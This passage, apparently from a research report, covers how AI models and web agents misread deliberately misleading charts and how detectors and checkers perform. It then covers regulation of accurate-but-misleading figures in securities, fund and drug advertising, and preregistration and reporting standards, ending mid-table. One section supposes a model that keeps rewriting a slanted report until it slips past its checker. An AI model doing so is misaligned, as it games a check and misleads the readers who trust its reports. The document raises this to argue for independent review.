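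A chart can be hard to read without being misleading. Stacking and 3D effects make values hard to read, so a model may get them wrong. An inverted axis leaves the values legible. It lowered models' accuracy about as much as a logarithmic scale did, but it led them more than twice as often to the wrong answer the chart was designed to suggest.

The ranking also depends on the charts and questions. In the two other sets, 3D effects did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 55 and 61 points. But in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of fair and misleading charts of the same data, and measured the extra error on a seven-point answer scale. 3D pie and ring charts had almost no effect, adding at most 0.09 points. Inverted axes added 2.0 to 2.6 points for eight of the models, but less than 0.4 for the two Gemini models. Much of the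 disagreement over 3D is probably because Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues required numerical answers within 5% of the true value, while Mahbub and colleagues asked for rough judgments.

Models and people share some of these weaknesses. Truncated axes make most people overestimate differences, and they increased GPT-4o's error by 0.38 points, but they had almost no effect on the two Gemini models. Inverted axes badly misled most of the models, but evidence that they mislead people is mixed. People find stacked bars hard to read even when the chart isn't designed to mislead. In a standard chart-reading test, members of the public gave the correct size of a segment only 38% of the time. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models a modified version of the test. On the same type of question, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100%, GPT-5.2 Pro 95% and Claude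 Opus 4.5 zero.

### From a misread chart to a wrong action

A misread chart can also lead a model to take the wrong action. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as web agents, which browse pages and fill in forms for a user. The 140 tasks included choosing which region to prioritise and which case to escalate. Each task had two versions that differed only in the chart.

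The agents completed 77.4% of tasks with fair charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. When an agent succeeded with the fair chart but failed with the misleading one, it made the specific wrong choice the chart suggested 89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with misleading charts, completing 54.3% of tasks, compared with 85.0% with fair ones. Across the 13 models, success with fair charts did not predict how well an agent resisted misleading ones.

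In one task, the agent had to find a city's largest source of water from a chart. Groundwater was drawn tallest, although its printed label was 29.8% and surface water's was 41.2%. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 chose groundwater, then listed the printed values and switched to surface water.

Warning agents that a chart might mislead, and advising them to check its axes and labels, helped only slightly, raising six models' average success from 40.8% to 45.6%. The models had averaged 76.4% with fair charts. Li and colleagues chose charts that could plausibly change a decision if misread, so their results don't show how often agents make such mistakes in everyday work.

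### Ways to detect a misleading chart

The simplest way to check a chart with a language model is to give it the image and a list of defined faults, and ask which ones apply. This requires no special training, but the chart's appearance may mislead the model just as it would a reader.

Another approach is to extract a chart's data before answering questions about it. In Mahbub and colleagues' version, a model writes down the chart's values, axis ranges and other features, then answers using both these notes and the image. This reduced the extra error from misleading charts by about half for GPT-4o and by three-quarters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but slightly increased it for two other models. Some failures came from misread values. In others, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the axis as inverted but still answered as if it weren't.

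A program can also check the axes against design rules. It first extracts the label and position of each tick mark. If evenly spaced ticks are labeled 80, 85, 90 and 95 from the bottom up, the axis is truncated. If they are labeled 95, 90, 85 and 80, it is inverted, and if they are labeled 10, 20, 40 and 45, the scale is uneven. These rules can't detect a bar that is too tall for its value, because they cover only the axis.

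Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, combine image reading with data recovery. One part of their system examines enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes without seeing the user's question, so a likely answer can't influence what it finds. It then writes a diagnosis and an instruction, such as to ignore the bars' heights and read the tick values. Another part extracts the text and numbers. A final step compares the two parts' outputs and must explain why the tempting answer is wrong.

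This method raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about misleading charts from 70.5% to 81.3%. For the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 60.7% without extra training and to 74.4% with it. The gain without training is less certain, because another table in the paper gives the model's starting accuracy as 52.1%, which would reduce the gain from 15 points to 9. Converting each chart to a table and answering from the table raised Qwen's accuracy by only 4 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that extracted text loses the layout, so a model can't always distinguish a data label from an axis tick.

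### How often detectors are right

A model can answer a question about a chart correctly without telling the reader that the chart is misleading. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect misleading charts, using Misviz, a collection of 2,604 real charts. About 69% have at least one of 12 design faults, and the rest are fair. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published precision (the share of flagged charts that were misleading) and the share of misleading charts caught.

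| Detector | Misleading charts caught | Fair charts flagged | Faults identified exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, from the image | 94% | 38% | 54% |
| o3, from the image | 90% | 31% | 59% |
| Trained classifier, image and axis values | 92% | 70% | 12% |
| Axis rules | 20% | 27% | 7% |

The axis rules did much better on computer-generated charts, where they flagged half of the misleading ones and 99% of their flags were correct. They failed on real charts mainly because the program that extracted the axis values had been trained on computer-generated ones.

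GPT-4.1's false alarms would matter more in everyday use, where most charts are fair. In the sample of Covid-19 posts described earlier, 12% broke a common design rule. If 120 of 1,000 charts were misleading, GPT-4.1 would catch about 113 of them but also flag about 334 fair ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

Newer models still raise many false alarms. Seto and colleagues gave three models definitions of possible faults and asked them to list any they found in 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones. On the corrected charts, Claude Opus 4.5 reported 250 faults that were not supposed to be there, GPT-5.2 Pro reported 418, and Gemini 3 Flash reported 625, or more than two per chart. Some of these are matters of opinion, since the most common one was that the chart was too small. All three models also did poorly on line charts that showed only selected data,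 although they read ordinary charts better than most people do.

Das and Mueller (2025), in *MisVisFix*, report much better results. Their system gives Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 a checklist of 74 possible faults and takes them through the chart step by step. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of faults found. According to Tonglet and colleagues, 80% of the charts in that test were misleading, so the system had relatively few chances to raise false alarms on fair charts.

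### The cost of training for robustness

Training a model to resist misleading charts can make it worse at reading ordinary ones. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on their own collection of charts. Its accuracy on new misleading charts from the same source rose by 12 to 49 percentage points, depending on the design, but its accuracy on ordinary charts from that source fell from 76.6% to 65.8%.

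Averaged equally across the misleading designs, the gain was about 21.5 points, compared with a loss of 10.9 on ordinary charts. If m is the share of charts that are misleading, the training raises overall accuracy only when

21.5m > 10.9(1 − m)

That requires more than about a third of charts to be misleading. If 12% were, overall accuracy would fall by about 7 points.

The training also transferred poorly to charts from other sources. Accuracy on ordinary charts fell by 11.7 points in one set and 23.9 in another. In the second set, it also fell for nine of the ten misleading designs tested.

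Zhang and colleagues report that their method doesn't have this drawback, but they tested only the untrained version on ordinary charts, so their results don't show how training affects accuracy on those charts. The untrained version answered 94.3% of questions correctly, compared with 88.5% for a different model.

### True figures in a misleading claim

Misviz leaves out charts that follow the design rules but mislead through incomplete data or a slanted title. Tonglet and colleagues say that detecting these would require very different methods. These charts matter because most of the misleading Covid-19 posts used charts with no design fault.

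In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 of those posts, half of them misleading. The models saw each chart with its caption and were told only that it might or might not mislead. GPT-5.4 did best, with a correlation of 0.23 between its verdicts and the original researchers' labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If its errors were split evenly between misleading and non-misleading posts, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some disagreements may be reasonable, since the labels are also judgments.

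Most of the models described the right kind of problem in a group of posts that used Sweden to argue about lockdowns, pointing to the choice of countries, dates and comparisons. But across the whole set of posts, the models gave similar explanations for misleading posts and fair ones, so a plausible criticism from a model is weak evidence that a post is misleading.

A checker that verifies each figure separately is likely to miss these problems. Consider the earlier claim that the inspection programme "halves serious failures and adds only 4 needless shutdowns per 10,000 site-years". The checker would split it in two:

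1. Failures fell from 4 to 2 per 10,000 site-years, so "halves" is correct.
2. Shutdowns rose from 30 to 34, so "adds only 4" is correct.

Both parts pass, and the checker would detect the mismatched framing only by comparing them. It also can't verify the baseline risk of failure, which the claim leaves out.

Selective time windows cause the same problem. Suppose a company had 4, 6, 5, 4 and 4 failures from 2021 to 2025. "Failures have fallen by a third since 2022" is true, but the 2025 figure is the same as the 2021 figure. A checker that looked up only 2022 and 2025 would approve the claim. One with all five figures could compare every pair of years and find that only two of the ten pairs show a fall of a third.

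Simple rules could catch some of these omissions. A program could flag any percentage change that appears without its starting value, or any benefit and harm given in different units. Detecting a poor comparison group takes more knowledge, because the checker has to work out which groups the presenter could have chosen.

A checker could avoid flagging harmless omissions by writing a fair summary of the full data and assessing whether a typical reader would draw a different conclusion from it than from the report. Researchers could test the checker on pairs of reports that contain only true figures, where one report in each pair omits a fact that changes the conclusion. To measure false alarms, some of the fair reports would need to have harmless omissions. The experiments on captioned charts don't show how well models would do with text alone.

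### When one model presents and checks

A company may use the same model to write a report and to check it, and the model may miss its own mistakes. MisVisFix partly shares this risk because Claude and GPT each find a chart's faults and draw corrected versions. It reduces the risk by showing the two models' corrections side by side and letting users upload the original data.

A model that checks its own work may repeat its mistakes. Suppose 10% of its reports are misleading. If an independent checker catches 90% of those, the ones it misses would make up 1% of all reports. If the model checks its own reports, misses half of the misleading ones because of a blind spot, and catches 90% of the rest, the ones it misses would make up 5.5% of all reports.

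The risk is greater if the presenter wants a slanted report, because the model can keep rewriting it until it passes. If each misleading draft has an independent 10% chance of getting past the checker, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten drafts will pass. As with repeated analyses, an outside reviewer would need a record of every attempt.

Using a different model as the checker should help if it makes different errors. Giving the checker the original data, and not just the finished chart, would also help because it wouldn't have to recover the numbers from an image. The checker could examine the data before seeing the presenter's conclusion, following Zhang and colleagues' approach. But if the presenter supplies only the favourable years, even an independent checker may be unable to determine what the other years would show.

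## Rules against accurate but misleading numbers

A ban on false statements can't stop a company from accurately advertising that its inspection programme "halves serious failures" while leaving out the extra shutdowns it causes. To prevent this, the law has to cover misleading omissions or require specific figures.

### Half-truths and silence

In US securities law, a true statement can count as fraud. Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also bans leaving out a material fact if the omission makes "the statements made" misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it significantly changed the overall picture.

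A *half-truth* is a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. A *pure omission* is silence in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

Macquarie owned a business that stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued. It argued that breaking another SEC rule, Item 303, which requires companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their income materially,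 was enough to break Rule 10b-5(b).

Moab and the US government pointed out that investors know companies have to report such trends, and could therefore reasonably take silence to mean there was nothing to report. In Milgrom's model of the salesman, silence signals bad news, but here a legal duty to disclose bad news makes silence reassuring. The Court replied that Moab and the government had ignored the words "statements made".

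Investors can still sue if an omission makes one of the company's statements misleading, and the SEC can enforce Item 303 itself. But Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach of Section 10 b Liability* notes that the Court did not explain when a half-truth misleads or what counts as a statement. Investors who sue under the rule must also show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless, so a company that used misleading figures out of habit might not be liable.

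### How a loss becomes a profit

US companies prepare their accounts under *generally accepted accounting principles*, or GAAP. A *non-GAAP measure* leaves out something that the nearest GAAP figure includes, or includes something that the GAAP figure leaves out. The table shows an invented software company's results in millions of dollars, ignoring interest and tax.

| | GAAP | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
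| Revenue and other income | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of sales | −60 | −60 |
| Other running costs | −30 | −30 |
| Staff pay in shares | −8 | Left out |
| Closing offices | −5 | Left out |
| Amortisation of software from a takeover | −4 | Left out |
| Profit or loss | −7 | 10 |

Each exclusion has a defence. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, the company may not close any more offices, and amortisation spreads out the cost of a past purchase. But without the shares the company would probably have had to pay its staff more cash, and if it closes offices every few years, closures are an ordinary cost of its business.

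Suppose that the year before, the company had a GAAP loss of $5 million and an adjusted profit of $8 million. It could now truthfully announce that adjusted profit rose 25%, even though its loss grew 40%.

### Companion figures and equal prominence

The SEC's *Regulation G* (2003) requires a company that publishes a non-GAAP measure to also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a *reconciliation* of the differences between the two. In this example, the reconciliation would start from the loss of 7 and add back 8, 5 and 4 to reach 10. If the chief executive gives the adjusted figure in a speech, the company can put the GAAP figure and reconciliation on its website, as long as the chief executive tells listeners where to find them.

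A separate rule, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, requires the GAAP figure in earnings releases and SEC filings to be at least as prominent as the adjusted one. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff answers last updated in December 2022, gives examples of violations. A company may not put the adjusted figure first, print it in larger type or chart it without an equally prominent chart of the GAAP figure. It also may not call the adjusted result "record performance" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently. The examples don't mention where a chart's axis should start.

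SEC staff enforce the order in which companies present GAAP and non-GAAP results. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* quotes a letter in which the staff told a company that had discussed its adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) before its net loss to put the GAAP results first.

Regulation G also bans misleading non-GAAP measures, even if the company provides the GAAP figure and the reconciliation. In the 2022 update to their guidance, SEC staff said that some measures could be so misleading that even extensive, detailed disclosure about each adjustment would not help. The Center for Audit Quality's *Updates to SEC Non-GAAP Financial Measures Compliance and Disclosure Interpretations (C&DIs)* (2023) compares the old and new wording. Staff had already warned against leaving out "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses". The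 update added that a cost counts as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals.

The invented company might therefore have to include the cost of its office closures, which would cut its adjusted profit to $5 million. But this warning doesn't cover share-based pay, the largest exclusion, because it is not a cash expense, so the company could still report an adjusted profit.

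The staff also object when a company leaves out one-off costs but keeps one-off gains. If $6 million of the company's income came from selling a building, also removing that gain would reduce adjusted profit from $10 million to $4 million.

The rule on the word "non-recurring" is easier to get round. A company can't call a cost "non-recurring" if a similar one arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two. But the rule bans only the description, so the company may still be able to leave out the cost if it drops the word.

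SEC staff still often wrote to companies about misleading measures in December 2025 (Ho, 2025, *SEC Officials*). Companies sometimes defend a measure on the grounds that their managers use it or investors expect to see it. An SEC official said that such reasons generally don't override the rules, and that a company should usually remove a misleading measure from its next filing, including from the earlier periods shown beside it. The equal-prominence rule could change because the SEC is reviewing Regulation S-K, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*.

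### IFRS 18

Companies in the UK, the EU and many other countries use international accounting standards (IFRS). One of these, IFRS 18, will bring many adjusted profits into the audited accounts for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027. The UK endorsed it in December 2025, according to Saffery's *IFRS 18*, and the EU published its adoption in February 2026, according to XBRL International's *EU officially adopts IFRS 18* (2026).

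The standard covers *management-defined performance measures*, which are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public to give management's view of its performance. *Reshaping performance* (2026), from the EU securities regulator ESMA, sets out what companies must disclose. A single note must explain why each measure is useful and how the company calculates it, reconcile it with the nearest IFRS figure, and show the tax effect of each adjustment. The note must also warn that other companies may use similar names for different measures. Measures that appear only in speeches, transcripts of speeches or social media posts are exempt. Cash flow measures are also excluded, because they are not subtotals of income and expenses.

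IFRS 18 is stricter about what companies disclose about their own performance measures than about how they calculate them. Cooper (2026), in *IFRS 18 MPMs*, sorts the adjustments companies can make into six kinds. He thinks many investors expect only the simplest kind, which removes particular costs. The most extreme kind includes income or expenses from events that never happened, such as the profit a company would have made without a pandemic. The IFRS Interpretations Committee concluded in a *Tentative Agenda Decision* (2026) that the standard permits even these adjustments, because restricting how companies calculate their measures might keep useful ones from investors.

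Critics say hypothetical profits can be abused and may confuse people. Cooper agrees that some measures can be bad and that investors should ignore those, but thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to restrict measures as some critics want. The decision was still not final in mid-October 2026.

The American and international approaches can differ on whether a number is acceptable. Suppose a customer pays $12 million in advance for a three-year subscription. The accounts spread the revenue at $4 million a year, but the company's adjusted profit counts all $12 million in the first year. SEC staff say they may consider this kind of change misleading, however well the company explains it. IFRS 18 allows a measure to use a method that the accounting standards forbid, if the company says so and explains the calculation.

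### Do adjusted profits inform or mislead?

Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues (2003) compared adjusted profits with GAAP operating profits in company press releases and found that the adjusted figures were more informative to investors and more likely to persist. If a company has just paid for damage from a large fire, for example, the adjusted figure may well be a better guide to next year's profits.

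However, Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman (2003) found that companies that excluded more expenses had lower cash flows in later years, and that investors did not fully allow for this when the companies reported their results.

Both findings could be true. An adjusted profit may predict future results better than the official one and still leave out costs that will recur. Investors' reactions to a measure can't show that it is sound, since they may react because they trust it too much. Both papers use data from before Regulation G, so they are better evidence of why regulators acted than of how well the rules have worked.

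Elliott (2006) tested the format more directly, in experiments on how companies present adjusted profits. Emphasising the adjusted figure influenced non-professional investors, and a reconciliation reduced that influence. This supports both equal prominence and the required reconciliation, though the experiments measured judgments and not real trades.

### Fund returns

An investment fund can truthfully advertise only its best period. To limit this, US rules require mutual funds, and most investment advisers who advertise their results, to give returns for one, five and ten years. For advisers, the SEC's marketing rule normally requires these periods to end at the close of the last calendar year. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* allows them about a month to calculate the new figures. Private funds don't have to use these periods.

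Suppose a fund gained 2% a year for nine years and then 40% in the tenth. Its average annual return is 40% over one year, 8.7% over five and 5.3% over ten. The longer periods make the 40% look much less typical, but all three averages include the good year, so they are well above the 2% the fund earned in each of the other years.

Advisers must also show returns after fees. A $10,000 investment that grows by 8% a year is worth about $21,600 after ten years. If fees take 1.5 percentage points a year, it is worth about $18,800, which reduces the gain by nearly a quarter. K&L Gates' *United States: New Year, New Marketing Rule FAQs* (2026) notes that advisers may use a model fee instead of the fees clients actually paid. The choice can matter because the net return of clients who paid 0.5% would overstate what a new client paying 1.5% should expect.

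SEC staff accept before-fee returns for part of a portfolio under certain conditions. According to Davis Polk's *SEC staff issues two new FAQs regarding compliance with Advisers Act marketing rule*, the adviser must show the whole portfolio's returns, both before and after fees, at least as prominently and over a period that includes the one used for the part. An adviser can therefore still highlight its best investments, but it must also show how the whole portfolio performed.

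### The warning about past performance

Advertisements for mutual funds must also warn that past returns don't guarantee future ones. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings*, tested this warning in an experiment. It neither made people less willing to invest in the advertised fund nor lowered the returns they expected. This may be because readers can accept that high returns aren't guaranteed and still think that a fund with high past returns will probably do well again.

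A stronger warning stated that funds that have beaten their peers generally don't continue to do so. It worked better, but Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010) reports that it did not completely dissuade the student participants. The researchers conceded that they had probably overstated how well warnings work, since participants were likely to read the ads more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine.

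Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) later ran seven experiments for *Fooled by Success* and also concluded that the SEC's disclosures don't work, because investors expect past trends to continue. The participants understood the disclosure, so clearer wording alone would probably not fix the problem.

Some of these researchers would consider banning the advertisements. Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, want at least a stronger warning and urge the SEC to think seriously about bringing back an earlier ban on advertising performance. They hope investors would then pay more attention to costs and risk. Taha (2021) argues more broadly against advertising any unusually good results, saying that disclosures can't stop such advertisements from deceiving people.

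A ban would remove the figure that misleads investors most directly, but companies might then advertise awards or famous managers rather than low fees. The required periods and warnings still let a company choose which fund to advertise, and even professionals often forget about the funds they aren't shown.

### Drug advertisements

US regulations require prescription drug advertisements to balance benefits and risks fairly. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration published guidance recommending that advertisements aimed at consumers give risks and benefits as absolute frequencies or percentages, and that companies include the absolute figure whenever they use a relative one. Under this guidance, an advertisement that says a drug "halves the risk of a stroke" should also say, for example, that 1% of patients on the drug had a stroke, compared with 2% of those on a placebo.

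The guidance is not binding, however, and a relative figure can still influence people even when an absolute one appears beside it. Journals and trial registries have separate standards for how scientists report results.

### Official statistics in the UK

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) relies mainly on public criticism. Anyone can ask it to look at a claim. It can publish a letter or statement, but it can't fine a politician or order a party to withdraw a figure.

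In June 2024, during an election campaign, Rishi Sunak claimed that Labour would raise taxes by £2,000 per working household. Labour disputed the costings. The Conservative Party had also added up four years of supposed increases to reach that figure, which amounted to about £500 a year. OSR said within days that someone hearing the claim could not have known it covered four years. It had recently criticised the same practice in claims about defence spending.

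A quick statement like this can help journalists challenge a claim while it still matters. But it may not reach most of the people who heard the original claim, and the effect of correcting a misleading chart partly fades within a week, even among people who saw the correction.

### How presenters get round the rules

| Tool | Example | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Required companion figure | GAAP profit beside adjusted profit | Promote a measure outside the rule, such as customer numbers |
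| Equal prominence | GAAP profit first in an earnings release | Lead with adjusted profit in an interview |
| Standard period | One-, five- and ten-year returns | Advertise only the funds that did well over those periods |
| General ban on misleading | Rule 10b-5(b) | Say nothing about the subject |
| Public correction | OSR statement | Keep repeating the claim |

Fixed formats are easy to check because an official or a simple program can see whether, for example, the GAAP figure comes first without deciding what investors would think. But the more precisely a rule defines what it covers, the easier it is for a presenter to find a similar figure outside the rule. A general ban on misleading claims can cover tricks that nobody foresaw, though judgments under it are slower, less predictable and made after people have already seen the claim.

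Regulation G combines the two approaches. A company must supply the companion figure, and it can still break the rule if the whole presentation misleads. Together, these requirements work better than either would alone against a company that responds to a ban on one misleading tactic by switching to the most similar one still allowed. Enforcement still depends on someone at the SEC noticing the problem, and on the problem being visible in what the company published.

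### Reports written by AI

None of these rules exempts a company because an AI system wrote the text or drew the chart. Regulation G applies to the company and anyone acting on its behalf, so a company that publishes an AI-written earnings release still has to include the GAAP figure and the reconciliation.

No regulator seems to have applied any of these rules to a misleading summary or chart produced by AI. In March 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, partly under the marketing rule, but for false claims about how they used AI.

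An investor who asks a chatbot to summarise a company's results may get less protection. The chatbot's developer is not normally acting for the company, so Regulation G would not require the chatbot to mention the $7 million loss when it reports the $10 million adjusted profit.

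## Fixing the analysis and the report format in advance

A presenter who commits to an analysis before seeing the results can't pick the most favourable one afterwards. *Preregistration* puts that commitment on a dated public record. A *reporting template* lists the figures that every report of a given kind must contain, which limits the presenter's choice of what to report. Neither can replace the other, because a company that preregistered its analysis of the inspection programme could still announce only that failures halved, and one that filled in a template could have tried 729 analyses to get the numbers for it.

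### How much a plan rules out

Preregistrations vary greatly in detail. A registry entry may list little more than the outcomes, while a *pre-analysis plan* also specifies which hypotheses the researchers will test and how.

The analyst of the inspection programme had six decisions to make, with three options for each, giving 729 possible specifications. Naming the outcome in advance cuts these to 243. If the estimates were independent, this would reduce the expected gain from picking the highest only from about 3.15 standard errors to 2.81. Fixing five of the six decisions would leave three specifications and a gain of 0.85 standard errors, and only a plan that fixes all six would remove the gain. In practice, naming the outcome probably reduces the gain by more than this, because results for different outcomes tend to differ more than results for one outcome with different control variables.

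The strictest version is the *Registered Report*, in which a journal's reviewers assess the plan before anyone collects data. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. The researchers can add exploratory analyses later, but any changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes a parapsychology journal that tried something similar in the 1970s.

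### Fewer positive results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered in advance and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit.

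Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant improvement in some other cardiovascular outcome. If researchers had been free to present those outcomes as the main result, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

This doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. The registered trials all came after the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebos were about equally common in both periods, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials.

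The earlier and later trials also measured different outcomes. By a rough count from the paper's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones judged success by measures such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are often easier to improve than death rates. This difference can't explain most of the drop, because among trials whose main outcome was deaths, heart attacks or similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

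In psychology, Scheel and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *An Excess of Positive Results*. They looked at the first hypothesis in each paper, which was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

Nobody assigned these studies to a format at random either. Psychologists may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, or for repeating disputed experiments, and those hypotheses would fail more often in any format. But the 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. If every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would still support only about 80% of them, so authors, journals or both were probably filtering out negative results.

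*Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons that found smaller gaps. In one, 64% of results were positive in preregistered studies and 79% in others. In the other, the shares were 48% and 66%. Both preregistered groups mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistrations, which don't oblige a journal to publish a disappointing result.

Planning Registered Reports in advance doesn't seem to make them less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports as more rigorous than comparable ordinary papers and about equally novel and creative.

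### Registration without a plan

Registration alone may do little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. One of their methods compares the number of results just above and just below a significance threshold. Without selection, the two numbers should be similar, so a surplus of barely significant results suggests p-hacking or selective publication.

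Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias. Of the 83 preregistered articles, the 44 that also had a pre-analysis plan showed less sign of both, at least around the 5% significance threshold.

Careful researchers may be more likely to write a plan, so the plan may not account for all of the benefit. The main economics registry doesn't require plans or vet them. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, since researchers who write one only because they have to could keep it vague.

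### Switched outcomes

A plan limits a presenter only if someone compares it with the report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and found undeclared departures from the plan in 58 (87%).

| Outcomes in the 67 trials | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
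| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials that omitted at least one primary outcome | 13 of 67 (19%) |

The choice of denominator matters here too. The 87% sounds much worse than the 19% because a trial counted towards it if even one secondary outcome was missing. Goldacre and colleagues also recorded only whether outcomes matched, not whether the changes made the treatment look better. They cite an earlier review of such research, in which switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials that had been checked for this.

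The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial, and few doctors would spend that long before deciding whether to prescribe a drug.

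Editors at another journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that changing them isn't necessarily bad science. That is true, but Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct reporting if the authors declared it. Goldacre's team also added two unplanned outcomes to their own study and disclosed this.

### What trial reports must contain

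The journals were supposed to be following CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. Under it, trial reports should give the result in each group and both the absolute and the relative effect for yes-or-no outcomes such as death. They should also declare any unplanned outcomes or analyses. The wording on effects is firmer than before. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025), an extension based on the 2010 version, states only that giving both "is recommended".

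Few authors followed the older advice. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which 8% to 20% of trial reports gave both measures. These figures may exaggerate the harm to readers. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, which found the 8%, counted only reports that gave both measures with confidence intervals. It argues that the event rate in each group plus one effect measure could be enough.

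Summaries of several trials have the same gap. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic reviews experience major limitations in reporting absolute effects*, checked 202 systematic reviews published in 2010. Only 73 (36.1%) gave an absolute effect for the outcome that mattered most to patients. Reviews with a significant result for that outcome gave one more often (46%) than reviews without (28%).

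Even when a review gave an absolute effect, it usually didn't say where the baseline risk came from. The absolute benefit depends on that baseline, so Alonso-Coello and colleagues recommend applying the relative effect to a range of baseline risks.

### Fact boxes

CONSORT is for readers of research papers. For patients, *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) proposes a one-page table showing how often each outcome happens with and without a drug. Its example is Abilify, as an extra treatment for depression. On a 60-point scale, patients who took it improved by an average of 3 points more than those on a placebo, and severe restlessness was 21 percentage points more common among them. The journal articles reporting the trials had charted the benefit on an axis that covered only 10 of the 60 points, and called the drug "well tolerated".

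In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with fact boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. In a second trial, of a heart drug, 72% of people who saw the fact box correctly stated the drug's benefit, compared with 9% of those who did not, according to Dartmouth Medicine. About 65% of those who did not see the box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

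These trials compared a box full of data with advertisements that mostly had none, so they show the value of the numbers more than of the table. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, isolated the effect of the table by giving 2,305 people in the UK the same facts as either a table or plain text. The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, which would put its average reader ahead of about 65% of those who read the text. After about six weeks, the advantage in recall was only 0.12 standard deviations. The format made no difference to whether people would recommend the treatment.

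That last result is not a failure, since a neutral format isn't meant to push people either way, but it does mean that better understanding and better decisions need separate tests. Brick and colleagues published their trial as a Registered Report, which makes it a useful check on earlier experiments, whose results had all favoured fact boxes. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial interest, as co-founders of the company Informulary.

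### A template for AI briefings

An operator could require an AI system to fill in a similar table whenever it summarises evidence for a decision. The example below uses the inspection programme and the invented results of its 729 specifications.

| Required entry | Inspection programme | What researchers have tested on people |
|---|---|---|
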